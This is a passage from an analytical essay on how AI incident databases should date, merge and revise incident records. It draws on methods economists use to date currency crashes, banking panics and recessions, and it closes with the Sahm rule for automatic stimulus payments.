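The AIID's order could give yet another result. If a regulator began investigating the lender in April of Year 2 and no source dates the start of the wrongful rejections, the editor would use April. The count would then be three in Year 1 and two in Year 2.

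Over a full year the effect is usually smaller, because late reports of the previous year's harm partly offset those that slip into the next year. If harm occurs at a steady rate and every report appears three months after the harm, about a quarter of each year's incidents are counted in the following year, but the yearly total stays the same.

A change in the delay is more of a problem. Suppose AI causes ten incidents a month, and each takes six months to become public. Then, in January, journalists start reporting new incidents immediately. That year they will report 120 new incidents plus 60 from the second half of the previous year. The annual total rises by 50%, from 120 to 180, even though AI caused no more incidents than before.

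### Which dates to keep

A database should store these dates in separate fields, because people need them for different purposes:

- The date of the cause, such as a software update, helps investigators find the version responsible. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping the same name.
- The dates of the first and last known harm show how long it continued, and the first is usually the right one for yearly counts.
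- The date of discovery shows how long the company knew about the problem before it told anyone.
- The date of the first public report shows whether journalists are finding incidents faster.
- The date and type of the first official response show how long people remained at risk after the authorities could have acted.
- The date of entry allows researchers to reconstruct what the database contained on a given day.

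Many of these fields will be empty at first, especially the date of discovery, which often becomes public only through a lawsuit or an investigation. Editors should leave them empty until they have evidence. If they know only that the lender's software was already rejecting people by April of Year 2, they can enter "no later than April, Year 2" for the first harm and put the investigation in its own field. They can then list the case under "date of harm unknown" in the yearly count, so that it doesn't create a false rise in Year 2.

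## When several small events count as one

The compiler of a chronology must decide what belongs to an event before dating its start and end. If a currency falls sharply in March and again in October, that could be two short crises or one that lasted eight months. Economists usually merge events that come close together in time, while AI databases mainly merge events that share a cause.

### How long a gap separates two crises

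In *Currency crashes in emerging markets*, Frankel and Rose (1996) looked for currency crashes in 105 developing countries between 1971 and 1992. They counted a crash when a currency fell by at least 25% against the dollar within a year and the fall was at least 10 points larger than the year before. (They measured falls in logarithms, so the 25% cut-off corresponds to a rise of about 28% in the local price of a dollar.) The second condition avoids counting a new crash every year in countries where high inflation regularly pushes the currency down by a quarter or more. For example, a 40% fall that follows a 38% fall doesn't count as a new crash.

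Even so, many countries met both conditions several times in quick succession, so Frankel and Rose excluded crashes that came within three years of each other. They found that the 25% cut-off barely affected their results, but the three-year window removed 74 of the 191 crashes, leaving 117. Frankel used almost the same rule in *Contractionary Currency Crashes in Developing Countries* (2005) and found 188 crashes in 103 countries between 1971 and 2003.

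Laeven and Valencia adapted the rule for currency crises, which they list alongside banking crises. They require the currency to fall by at least 30%, and the fall must again be at least 10 percentage points larger than the year before. If a country keeps qualifying, they count only the first year of each five-year window. They count 236 currency crises for 1970–2017 and acknowledge that the list changes with the thresholds.

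Here are their two thresholds applied to an invented currency:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the currency | 5% | 35% | 20% | 40% | 55% | 58% | 30% | 45% | 10% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Qualifies? | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | | | Yes | |

The currency falls by at least 30% in seven of the twelve years, but only five of those falls are at least 10 percentage points larger than the previous year's. The number of crises then depends on the window. In the simplest version, each counted crisis blocks any others until its window ends. In a stricter version, every qualifying year restarts the window, even if that year doesn't count as a new crisis.

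| Window | Crises in the simple version | Crises in the stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 (Years 2, 4, 5, 8, 11) | 5 (Years 2, 4, 5, 8, 11) |
| Three years | 4 (Years 2, 5, 8, 11) | 3 (Years 2, 8, 11) |
| Five years | 2 (Years 2, 8) | 1 (Year 2) |

The same twelve years can therefore be counted as anywhere from one crisis to five. A compiler who says only that crises must be "at least three years apart" could mean either version of that rule, and one version gives four crises while the other gives three.

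A long window can also join events that have little in common. The simple five-year window merges the Year 11 crisis into the Year 8 crisis, although the currency was fairly stable in between. It also dates the first crisis to Year 2, when the currency fell by 35%, so anyone who reads only that year's figure will miss the 58% fall in Year 6.

Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan handled the same problem for recessions by setting minimum lengths. Their computer program, published in 1971, smooths a monthly series such as industrial output and finds its peaks and troughs. It then deletes any expansion or contraction shorter than five months, and any full cycle (from one peak to the next, or one trough to the next) shorter than fifteen months. When the program deletes a short recovery, the recessions on either side count as one.

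The US economy peaked in January 1980 and again in July 1981, with a recession after each peak. The peaks were 18 months apart, so the 15-month minimum keeps the recessions separate. If the second peak had come four months earlier, the program would have merged the two recessions. The five-month minimum would also delete the recession of February to April 2020, one of the steepest on record. The committee that dates US recessions counted it because the fall was so deep. A minimum length helps remove noise from a series, but it can miss disasters that happen quickly.

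### Three banks make a panic

Bank runs develop over days, so a window of several years would combine unrelated panics. Jalil (2015), in *A New History of Banking Panics in the United States, 1825–1929*, used a much shorter gap and also required evidence of a connection between panics.

Jalil searched the indexes of three financial newspapers for terms such as "bank failure" and "suspension" (when a bank stops paying out deposits), then read the articles. He counts an episode as a panic only if it includes both runs and suspensions and involves at least three banks. Each report must refer to trouble at other banks or to a general panic, so three unconnected failures in the same week don't qualify. The panic ends once a full calendar month has passed without any report of a run or suspension.

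The panic of 1857 shows how the rule works. According to Jalil's online appendix, an Ohio insurance company failed on 24 August and runs followed in many parts of the country. Philadelphia's banks suspended payments on 25 September and New York's on 13 October. No quiet month separated these events, so they count as one panic. Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers instead identified panics by looking for quarters when short-term interest rates jumped by more than a percentage point. Rates jumped in two successive quarters of 1893, so their list has two panics where Jalil has one that ran from May to August.

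Jalil found 27 panics in all, seven of them major. The nationwide panic of October and November 1907 and a smaller one in New York in January 1908 count separately, because December was quiet. A rule that required two quiet months and ignored everything else would have merged them. It would also have merged two other pairs, reducing the total to 24:

| First panic | Quiet month | Second panic |
|---|---|---|
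| Pennsylvania, March 1842 | April | New Orleans, May–June 1842 |
| Nationwide, October–November 1907 | December | New York City, January 1908 |
| Boston, August–September 1920 | October | North Dakota, November 1920–February 1921 |

The 1907 panic began in New York, so the trouble there two months later may well have been part of it. It's harder to see a connection between Boston and North Dakota. A longer gap would therefore have corrected one doubtful split but caused at least one bad merger. No gap gets every case right, which is why it is useful that Jalil requires the reports themselves to connect the banks.

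### Reports, variants and campaigns

Gaps in time are less helpful for grouping AI incidents, because one piece of software can cause the same harm in hundreds of places on the same day and again a year later. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies more on whether events share a system and a cause.

Follow-up news is the simplest case. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident.

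Repeats of the same failure are harder to count. McGregor and colleagues considered this in 2022, when the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If people started to report every Palestinian whom the system misidentified, and each case needed its own incident, the reports would soon take up all of the editors' time. They proposed making the first case an incident and the rest its "variants", numbered so that AIID:500.3 would be a variant of incident 500. In a blog post on the proposal, they added that large collections of variants could help developers test their systems for known failures.

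The current guide defines a variant as a separate event that involves the same system, a substantially similar cause and substantially similar harm. The 2022 definition was slightly stricter and required the same cause. Someone who counts only incident numbers will count one event where there may have been thousands, and won't notice if the number of variants doubles.

Editors usually don't label an event a variant if they can't identify the system involved. A hundred wrong answers from one named chatbot could therefore become one incident with 99 variants, while a hundred scams with unidentified voice-cloning tools could become a hundred incidents. The count would depend on whether investigators identified the tools, not on how much harm the tools did. Editors can also open a new incident for a repeat if calling it a variant would obscure who was involved, where it happened or how institutions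 responded.

A coordinated campaign can count as one incident if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Version 2 of the guide, dated 1 October 2026, clarifies that editors may list both a campaign and an event within it if the event has something useful of its own, such as a separate date, victim or official response. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every post, image, transaction or target.

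The rule helps readers who want to know what happened to a particular company, since they don't have to find it inside an entry about an international fraud ring. But it leads to double counting when someone adds up the records. Suppose a ring uses cloned voices to steal €5 million from 3,000 victims, including €2 million from one company. If the company's case also has its own record, the database shows two incidents and €7 million of losses.

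Editors link a campaign and a smaller event within it as "related incidents", but they use the same label for events that merely share an actor, a mechanism or a lawsuit. A researcher who deleted every related incident to avoid double counting would also lose incidents that should be counted separately. A "part of" label would solve this, because software could then leave out the smaller event whenever the campaign is already in the total.

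### Adding up incidents with the same root cause

EU financial law has a more formal way to merge by cause. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which tries out reporting rules on ten AI incidents, describe its numerical limits:

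- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU member states
- a cost of more than €100,000.

A failure generally counts as major only if it affects critical services and exceeds at least two of the limits. Firms must also add up smaller failures from the past six months that have the same root cause.

Suppose a software fault cuts off 40,000 of a bank's two million customers for an hour in February, another 40,000 in April and another 40,000 in June. Each outage costs the bank €45,000. No single outage exceeds a reporting limit, but together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €135,000, so the bank must report them as one major incident. If the same 40,000 customers lost access each time, the bank would exceed only the limit on cost. Anyone who merges incidents therefore needs to know whether they affected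 the same people.

Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 has no provision for adding up incidents. The EU's AI Act refers to harm that can spread at scale, but has no rule for detecting patterns. Such a rule would be valuable because developers often know when one fault has caused many small failures.

A rule that groups events by root cause would also be harder to apply, because a cause can be narrow or broad and the count depends on which one the investigator chooses. When lawyers file documents that cite invented cases, the cause might be one firm's decision to skip its usual checks, or it might be that language models make things up. The narrow reading gives each firm its own incident, while the broad one combines filings by hundreds of unrelated lawyers in dozens of countries into a single incident, which isn't useful. A workable rule would group events by a cause that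 someone could fix with one action, such as withdrawing an update or repairing a filter.

Another difficulty is deciding who adds up the events. If each firm adds up only its own failures, a faulty component from a shared supplier could cause small outages at thirty banks without any bank exceeding the limits. AI has this problem on a larger scale, because one developer's model may run inside thousands of other companies' products. Only the developer, or a regulator that collects reports from all those companies, could see the total.

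### Merging records from three databases

Anyone who combines databases must also find the records that describe the same event. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor (AIM), using software and a language model in several steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. The model removed AIM events that no AIID or AIAAIC record covered if nobody had come to harm or AI had played no part.
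3. Software grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other.
4. The model divided each group into incidents. It joined records of the same occurrence or continuous episode, along with later lawsuits and fines. It kept apart separate events of the same kind and the same harm by different actors.
5. The model compared doubtful pairs, including pairs of records that human editors had already chosen to keep separate. If it judged a pair to be the same incident, it judged the pair twice more without seeing its first answer, and the majority decided.

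This produced 9,001 incidents, including the 1,901 that the researchers matched to financial filings.

The last step reflects the researchers' preference for keeping uncertain records apart. If the model answers "different", that answer is final, but "same" needs a second vote. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time in either direction and its errors are independent. It would then wrongly merge about 2% of the pairs that describe different incidents and fail to merge about 11% of the pairs that describe the same one. In practice, a model asked the same question three times will often repeat its mistake, so the protection against wrong mergers is probably weaker than this.

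The 45-day limit can also keep duplicates from being merged. AIID records are meant to give the date of the harm, while AIM records give the date of the news report. Where the researchers knew both the record's date and when the harm began, the record's date was typically 117 days later. If a biased hiring tool caused harm in spring and the press reported it in autumn, the two databases' records would probably stay separate unless they shared an article or an AIID number. Slow-moving harms such as discrimination may therefore have more duplicate records than car crashes do.

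The model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on 100 incidents, scoring 0.92 where 1 is perfect agreement. But those labels covered things like the type of risk and who suffered the harm, and a model that labels incidents well can still merge them badly. People could test the merging by checking a sample of pairs, including pairs that the model kept apart.

### The Grok deepfakes

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. At that rate, Grok would produce more images in under 20 minutes than there are incident numbers in the AIID, so editors could not have given each image its own record.

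The number of entries depends almost entirely on the merging rule:

| Rule | What it joins | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| One record per image | Nothing | Millions |
| One record per victim | Images of the same person | Unknown |
| Jalil's one-month gap | Images until a month passes without new reports | One, or more if the images return after a quiet month |
| AIID variants | Events with the same system and a similar cause and harm | One incident with variants |
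| AIID campaign | Acts that belong to one coordinated operation | Probably none, because most users acted separately |
| DORA's shared root cause | Images that the same missing safeguard allowed | One |

The AIID's rules point to one main incident, perhaps with a few extra records for people whose cases had their own consequences, such as a lawsuit. Allmendinger and colleagues' rules would probably also give one incident, because they treat a platform as responsible for an AI system that answers in public, which makes this one continuous episode by one system and one company. If the same users had made the same images at home with free software, these rules would count the cases separately, as the same harm by different actors, and the total could rise from one to thousands even though the victims would be no better off.

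Merging also changes how serious the event looks. On a five-level scale, Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3, and the whole pattern 4 or 5. However, when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the case reached level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, because the descriptions don't cover distress and loss of dignity well. A merging rule therefore doesn't settle how severe the combined event is, even when a regulator knows it involved millions of images.

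Rules based on time and rules based on cause could also give different end dates for the episode. Suppose the company adds a filter, the images stop, and three months later users find a way around it. This is a second event under Jalil's rule, but it might be the same event under DORA's if investigators decide that the filter never fixed the original fault. DORA's limit is six months, so a gap of seven months would make it a new event under both rules.

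### Harm with no beginning or end

The Grok images had a first day, but some harm can't be dated that way. Gomez and colleagues use the term *standing condition* for continuing harm that affects many people, with no clear start or end and no single event to point to. Their main example is psychological harm from talking to chatbots.

According to OpenAI figures reported by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, roughly 500,000, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found a severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their judgement, in fewer than one in 1,000, though the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither figure measures how many people the chatbots harmed, but suppose ChatGPT had worsened the mental health of all 500,000.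 How many incidents would that be in a year?

One record per person gives 500,000 incidents if the same people are affected every week, and 26 million if different people are affected each week. Counting everything with the same cause as one incident gives one. Jalil's rule also gives one, but that incident never ends, because no month passes without new cases. A five-year window would produce a "new" incident every five years only because the window had run out.

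The start date is just as arbitrary. A compiler could use the day the chatbot launched, but that probably predates the harm. The day the first user became ill is unknowable, and using the day the company began to measure the problem would make it look as if measurement caused the harm.

A standing condition is different from a single incident that lasts a long time. If a city's faulty benefits software causes harm for two years, an editor can record it as one incident with two dates, because a known update started the errors and there is a list of affected families. Better records would help measure the harm from a standing condition, but they wouldn't reveal a boundary, because it has none.

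Some people are always out of work, so economists track unemployment as a rate, which governments publish every month, rather than as a series of events. The committee that dates recessions looks at when jobs and output start to rise or fall. AI researchers could treat ongoing harms the same way, publishing the rate of harm and recording an event only when that rate changes sharply. Gomez and colleagues suggest something similar for regulators, who would act on abnormal changes in the rate.

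Frankel and Rose's second condition for a currency crash requires the currency's fall to speed up. A country whose currency falls by 40% every year therefore has one crash at most, in the year the fall speeds up. The country still has a serious problem in the other years, but the list of crashes doesn't show it. A list of sudden changes in chatbot harm would have the same gap, so it needs to include the rate of harm as well.

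### Merging too much and merging too little

In a list that other researchers will reuse, a duplicate is usually the smaller mistake, because they can still find and remove it.

When a law has a severity threshold, failing to combine related events can be a worse mistake than combining unrelated ones. The bank in the DORA example would have nothing to report if it treated its three outages separately, so a company that wants to avoid reporting has a reason to split one large failure into several small ones. A company that worries about its reputation has a reason to combine incidents, since one incident with 400 variants looks better in a database than 401 incidents. The company involved therefore shouldn't be the only one to decide which events count as one.

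Splitting events too finely can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose one gang carries out 40 voice-cloning scams in the spring, the police arrest its members in May, and a new law against voice cloning takes effect in June. With 40 separate records, the number of scams drops sharply just as the law begins, and a researcher may conclude that the law works. If all 40 are recorded as the work of one gang, the arrests are the more likely explanation. Frankel and Rose saw a milder form of this problem even after applying their window. Their crashes cluster in the early to mid-1980s, and they warn that these probably aren't independent.

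Merging too many events into one record hides repetition. If hospital software ranks urgent patients too low in March, the supplier announces a fix, and the same error happens again in September, the most important fact is that the fix failed. A single record dated March could easily leave that out.

A database can avoid most of these trade-offs by keeping one record for each separately documented event and giving related records a shared group number. It should also state whether they share a system, a root cause or a campaign. Researchers can then count events or groups, depending on their question. They can merge small records in seconds, but they would have to go back to the original sources to split a large one. Cases like Grok, where nobody could document every image, will need a single record with separate estimates of the number of images and the number of people in them.

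## Judging at the time and judging with hindsight

An editor who records an event on the day the news breaks has to choose its date, severity and group from the first few reports. A year later, a court or an engineer may have established what happened, and some of those choices will turn out to be wrong. An editor can instead wait until the facts are clear, or decide early and correct the record later, and economists have tried both.

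### Why the recession committee waits

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) set up its Business Cycle Dating Committee in 1978 to date US recessions. The committee looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, though it makes exceptions for extreme falls like the one in 2020.

According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee mainly reads six monthly series, with the money figures adjusted for inflation:

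- personal income, excluding government transfers such as unemployment benefits
- jobs on employers' payrolls
- employment as measured by a survey of households
- consumer spending
- manufacturing and trade sales
- industrial production.

The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* names income and payroll jobs as the two that have counted most in recent decades.

The committee waits to announce a peak partly because it must be confident that if the economy started growing again the next day, this would be a new expansion and not a continuation of the old one. It also waits because statisticians revise the data. In September 2026, figures for real personal income without transfers showed it still below its January 2025 level. After a revision to the price index, the series was 1.6% above that level, as the economics blog Econbrowser reported in *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026). Anyone who had relied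 on the earlier figures might have thought the economy was stagnant when it was growing.

The delays have been long, especially for troughs:

| Recession (peak to trough) | Peak announced | Months after the peak | Trough announced | Months after the trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981–November 1982 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
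| July 1990–March 1991 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
| March–November 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007–June 2009 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| February–April 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

The committee's average delay in announcing a turning point is about 7 months for a peak and 15 for a trough. Two of these recessions had already ended when the committee announced their start, and a third was in its last month. In April 2010, ten months after the trough, the committee met and declined to date it, as Frankel, one of its members, wrote in *NBER Committee Holds Off Declaring Recession’s 2009 End Until It is Sure*.

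In return, the dates have been stable. The committee has never changed one it announced, although it says it would if it found a mistake. This doesn't prove that every date is right, because the committee decides whether to reopen a case. In August 2026, its website still gave April 2020 as the most recent turning point. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, though jobs lagged behind output.

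A government that can't wait a year for a recession date can use a faster signal, such as the Sahm rule, which is based on rises in the unemployment rate.

### How hindsight can distort a list of crises

Waiting can also bias the compiler, who by then knows what happened next. Romer and Romer (2015), in *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, warn that researchers may look a little harder for a financial crisis when they know a severe recession followed. Bank trouble that had little effect is easier to forget.

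Suppose 20 countries have equally serious bank failures. GDP then falls by 6% in ten of them and by 1% in the other ten, so the average fall is 3.5%. Decades later, a historian compiles a list of crises. She investigates the ten deep slumps and finds the bank failures that came before them, but she notices only two of the other ten cases. Her list has twelve crises with an average fall of 5.2%. Anyone using it would overestimate the damage that usually follows bank failures, even though every entry is accurate.

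Hindsight can also lead researchers to date the start of a crisis too early. Reinhart and Rogoff date Norway's banking crisis from 1987, four years earlier than Laeven and Valencia do. Romer and Romer found that Norway's central bank did discuss financial problems in 1987 but described them as minor. A researcher who knows about the later crisis can easily mistake such remarks for evidence that it had already begun.

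### Reading what people wrote at the time

Romer and Romer's remedy was to classify each country using only what analysts had written at the time. In *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (2017), they used the *OECD Economic Outlook*, which has described each member country's economy twice a year since 1967, typically in about 2,000 words. They covered the 24 countries that belonged to the OECD in 1973, from 1967 to 2012.

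They looked for signs that lending had become more costly for banks, for reasons to do with the banks themselves. These signs included more expensive funding, mounting bad loans and a reluctance to lend to sound borrowers. They didn't count a general rise in interest rates, because it can make loans more expensive even when banks are healthy.

*Appendix A Extension of the Measure of Financial Distress* (2019) extends the series to 2017 and to six more countries. The relevant entries were found by first searching for words such as "bank", "crisis", "rescue" and "squeeze", then reading the matches closely. From the December 2007 issue onwards, the search returned so many matches that every volume was read in full.

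They graded each half-year from 0 (no distress) to 15. The scale has five categories, each with three steps:

| Category | Score | What the OECD's analysts described | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit disruption | 1–3 | Strains worth mentioning, but without significant effects on the whole economy | Germany, late 1974: 2 |
| Minor crisis | 4–6 | Significant problems that affected lending or growth but weren't central to the outlook | France, early 1996: 5 |
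| Moderate crisis | 7–9 | Severe, widespread problems, central to the country's economic performance | Sweden, early 1993: 8 |
| Major crisis | 10–12 | Large obstacles to lending in nearly all of the financial system | Japan, early 1998: 11 |
| Extreme crisis | 13–15 | The same, but worse, with terms such as "dire straits" | Japan, late 1998: 13 |

Most other lists would count an episode as a crisis from a score of about 7. A small misjudgement between 6 and 7 changes a graded score by only one point, but it adds or removes a whole crisis on a yes-or-no list.

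Romer and Romer then estimated what happened to GDP after a typical crisis. At its lowest point, it was about 6% below where it would otherwise have been. The figure fell to 4% when they allowed for the fact that output is always more volatile in some countries, and leaving out Greece alone lowered the original estimate by more than a percentage point. Their 2015 version, which ended before the global financial crisis, gave a maximum loss of 4.2%, or 3.0% without Japan. (None of these figures shows how much of the loss the banks caused, since a recession can also damage banks.)

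These losses are smaller than many economists expected, but hindsight bias doesn't seem to be the main reason. Romer and Romer applied the same method to the older lists, using the same countries and years. If those lists had included many crises because recessions followed them, the estimated losses should have been larger. They were similar in the 2017 study and smaller in the 2015 version. Romer and Romer attribute the larger losses found in earlier research mostly to simpler statistical methods and to the inclusion of poorer countries and the years before the Second World War.

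The comparison doesn't rule out exaggeration in the older lists, because wrong dates usually make an estimated effect look smaller and could have hidden it. But it does suggest that hindsight has affected the timing of crises on these lists more than their estimated cost. In the United States, for example, Reinhart and Rogoff date the start of the savings and loan crisis to 1984 and Laeven and Valencia date it to 1988, while the OECD's analysts described no noticeable distress until 1990.

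Another reason not to judge a crisis by the recession that followed is that the recession depends partly on how the government was able to respond. In *Why Some Times Are Different*, Romer and Romer (2017) found that output fell by less than 1% after a crisis if the government had room to cut interest rates and borrow more, but by almost 10% if it had neither option. A compiler who grades crises by lost output would therefore give two equally damaged banking systems very different scores if only one government had these options.

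### What people at the time can miss

Analysts judging events at the time also get things wrong. The OECD publishes its reports, and member governments have some say in them, so its analysts might play down a problem to avoid starting a panic.

Romer and Romer reply that the reports often discuss bank trouble, and that a scale starting with minor strains should catch most serious cases even if the wording is mild. They also checked eight crises from Laeven and Valencia's list against central banks' annual reports, the *Wall Street Journal* and International Monetary Fund staff reports, which were usually confidential and often blunt.

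For the United States, Japan and Norway, these sources supported the new dates over the older ones. They also broadly supported the decision to record no distress in Spain in the late 1970s and early 1980s, where both older lists show a crisis. But all three sources described significant distress in Turkey in the 1980s, which the OECD's reports had missed. The OECD was also about half a year late in reporting the crises in Finland and Sweden and the later one in Turkey, partly because each issue went to press before the half-year was over.

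These checks can't reveal something that everybody missed at the time. Japan never scored above 6 on Romer and Romer's scale from 1991 to 1996, when most of its major banks were close to insolvency. The low scores may still be correct, because the scale measures how hard it was for banks to lend, and a nearly insolvent bank can keep lending if regulators allow it. An economist who wants to know when the losses built up needs evidence that came out later.

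Romer and Romer also couldn't set aside what they knew about later events. When they read a report from 1997, they knew Japan's worst year was about to follow. They partly guard against hindsight by publishing an explanation for every score, so other researchers can check the wording.

### What the first reports of an AI incident get wrong

Early reports of AI incidents are often less reliable than an OECD survey. A politician may dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, or a company may blame "the algorithm" for a decision its staff made. The known number of victims may grow from one to several hundred once a lawyer asks others to come forward, and an injured person may die weeks after the last article about the case.

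Some of these questions never get an answer. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in the database and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Outsiders usually can't see how a system worked or count everyone it affected. Even the developer may not know, because customers adapt the system to their own needs, and its logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. Mandatory reporting would therefore still leave gaps.

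The but-for test may also have no certain answer, and dates can be just as hard to establish. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the government eventually resigned. Paeth and colleagues note that it is still unclear exactly when the faulty algorithm was first used.

They recommend recording the uncertainty instead of waiting for it to disappear. In one of the classification schemes they studied, which covers the technical causes of failures, an editor labels each finding "known" or "potential", saves the relevant passage from the source and explains the choice. Other editors can later upgrade a finding from potential to known, or downgrade it. At the time of the study, only 188 incidents had been through this process.

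AI databases may also have a version of the economists' hindsight bias. If a chatbot gives a thousand people the same dangerous advice and one of them dies, lawyers and journalists will search through that person's conversations and nobody else's. The database will then include the death but none of the 999 harmless cases, which makes the advice look deadlier than it was. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against the related mistake of treating a later recall or verdict as proof that the risk was obvious on the day of the incident.

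### Why the latest months look quiet

Many incidents reach a database months after they occur, so the most recent months always look quieter than they were. Suppose AI causes 150 incidents every month and editors eventually record them all:

| Time since the month of the harm | Share usually in the database by then | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 100% | 150 |
| 12 months | 80% | 120 |
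| 6 months | 60% | 90 |
| 3 months | 40% | 60 |
| 1 month | 20% | 30 |

A chart of these figures would show incidents falling by 80% in two years, even though nothing had changed. A researcher can correct for the delay with a simple formula:

*Estimated total = incidents in the database so far ÷ share usually in the database by then*

For the month that ended six months ago, the estimate is 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 incidents, so about 60 have yet to be recorded.

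The estimate is less certain for more recent months. If each incident independently has a 60% chance of being in the database after six months, a count of 90 gives an estimate of 150, and the true total is probably between about 130 and 170. If the chance is 20% after one month, a count of 30 gives the same estimate, but the likely range is about 100 to 200. Each new record then raises the estimate by five, so several records added in one afternoon can look like a surge in harm.

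To find the usual shares, the researcher has to check how many older incidents were in the database after one month, three months and so on. Any incident from the last six months that is already in the database was added in less than six months, so a researcher who used only those would wrongly conclude that none take longer. In practice the share never quite reaches 100%, because some incidents are added many years late, so it is better to estimate how many incidents the database will contain after a fixed period, such as three years.

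The correction assumes that reports arrive as quickly as they used to. If journalists or editors have become faster and 75% of incidents are now recorded within six months, a count of 90 implies a total of 120, not 150.

The correction can also go wrong when the mix of incidents changes. Suppose 80% of car crashes but only 20% of discrimination cases reach the database within six months. With 100 crashes and 50 discrimination cases, the database would contain 80 + 10 = 90 incidents after six months, or 60% of the total. If a later period has 50 crashes and 100 discrimination cases, the database would contain only 40 + 20 = 60 of them after six months. Dividing by 0.6 gives an estimate of 100, so incidents would appear to have fallen by a third even though the true total is still 150. Correcting each type of harm separately would avoid this mistake, if there are enough cases of each type to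 estimate the delay.

### Keeping both judgements

A researcher can estimate these delays only if the database stores the date of each entry or keeps its vintages. The AI Incident Database publishes downloadable snapshots, which serve as vintages. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to note the date of the copy they use, because totals can change without any new incident. For example, a company's count may rise if editors discover that two names refer to the same company and merge them.

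The database is less systematic about recording why an entry changed. Its guide tells editors to correct errors openly and to explain any change to what an incident covers. But notes about later developments are optional, and editors express doubt with words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly" rather than a level of confidence. A researcher who compares two snapshots can see that an entry changed, but may not be able to tell whether new evidence emerged or an editor took a different view of the same evidence.

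A better record would keep the first judgement alongside the later ones. Here is an invented example, in which traffic lights fail at a junction and two cars collide:

| Date | Status | Confidence that AI contributed | Known harm | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, Year 1 | Provisional incident | 60% | Two people injured | A newspaper blames the city's new AI traffic control |
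| 3 September, Year 1 | Provisional incident | 80% | Three people injured | Six-month review: the city confirms that the AI was running the lights |
| 3 March, Year 3 | Withdrawn | 5% | Two people injured, one dead | Two-year review: investigators trace the fault to a power supply |

Under the third row, the crash no longer counts as an AI incident, but its record remains. A researcher studying how AI affects road safety would leave the case out. Someone judging whether the city acted sensibly in September should use the second row, because the city could not have known about the power supply.

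Confidence levels also help with counting. If a database has 50 provisional incidents rated at 80% and another 50 at 40%, editors should expect about 60 of the 100 to be real AI incidents. The reviews then show how accurate the ratings are. If they confirm only half of the cases rated at 80%, the editors have been too confident, and researchers can discount the latest provisional figures accordingly.

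The reviews need to follow a schedule, because otherwise editors will mostly return to cases that become famous or reach court. These are likely to be the most serious cases, so their records would become more accurate while false alarms stayed on the list. The AI Incident Database has recently gained about 50 incidents a month, so reviewing each one twice would mean about 100 reviews a month, which is probably too many for its small team. A random sample of 20 a month would still show how often early classifications turn out to be wrong.

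The log should also state whether each change came from new evidence about the event, a new editorial rule, or a second editor's opinion. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduce disagreement between the people who label incidents but don't remove it. If a database widens its definition in October and reclassifies 40 old cases as incidents, readers should be able to see that the count rose because the definition changed, not because the world became more dangerous that month.

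For older incidents with no record of a first judgement, researchers could copy Romer and Romer and grade each case using only the articles from its first week. People who don't remember the case should do the grading. A language model may be a poor choice, even if given only the early articles, because its training data may include later coverage of how the case ended.

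## Rules that act when an incident is declared

Acting on a mistaken trigger is harder to undo than misclassifying an incident in a database, which an editor can easily correct two years later. A government that has sent money to every household can't easily get it back, and a company that shuts down a working product loses customers even if it restarts the next day. A trigger therefore needs a definition that people can apply before the facts are clear and that is right often enough to justify acting on it.

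### The Sahm rule

US households usually get emergency payments in a recession only after Congress passes a law, and by then many people have lost their jobs. The economist Claudia Sahm (2019), in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed sending the money automatically once unemployment had risen by a set amount:

*Sahm indicator = average unemployment rate over the last three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months*

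Payments start when the indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points. Averaging unemployment over three months reduces the effect of a single unusual month. Sahm used a rise in unemployment rather than a fixed level because the normal rate changes over time, so 5% can be high in one decade and low in another.

The payments would total 0.7% of GDP in the first year, or about 1% of consumer spending. Growth in consumer spending slows by about two percentage points in a typical recession, so the money would offset roughly half the slowdown. Sahm would repeat the payments in later years only if unemployment had risen by at least two points in total.

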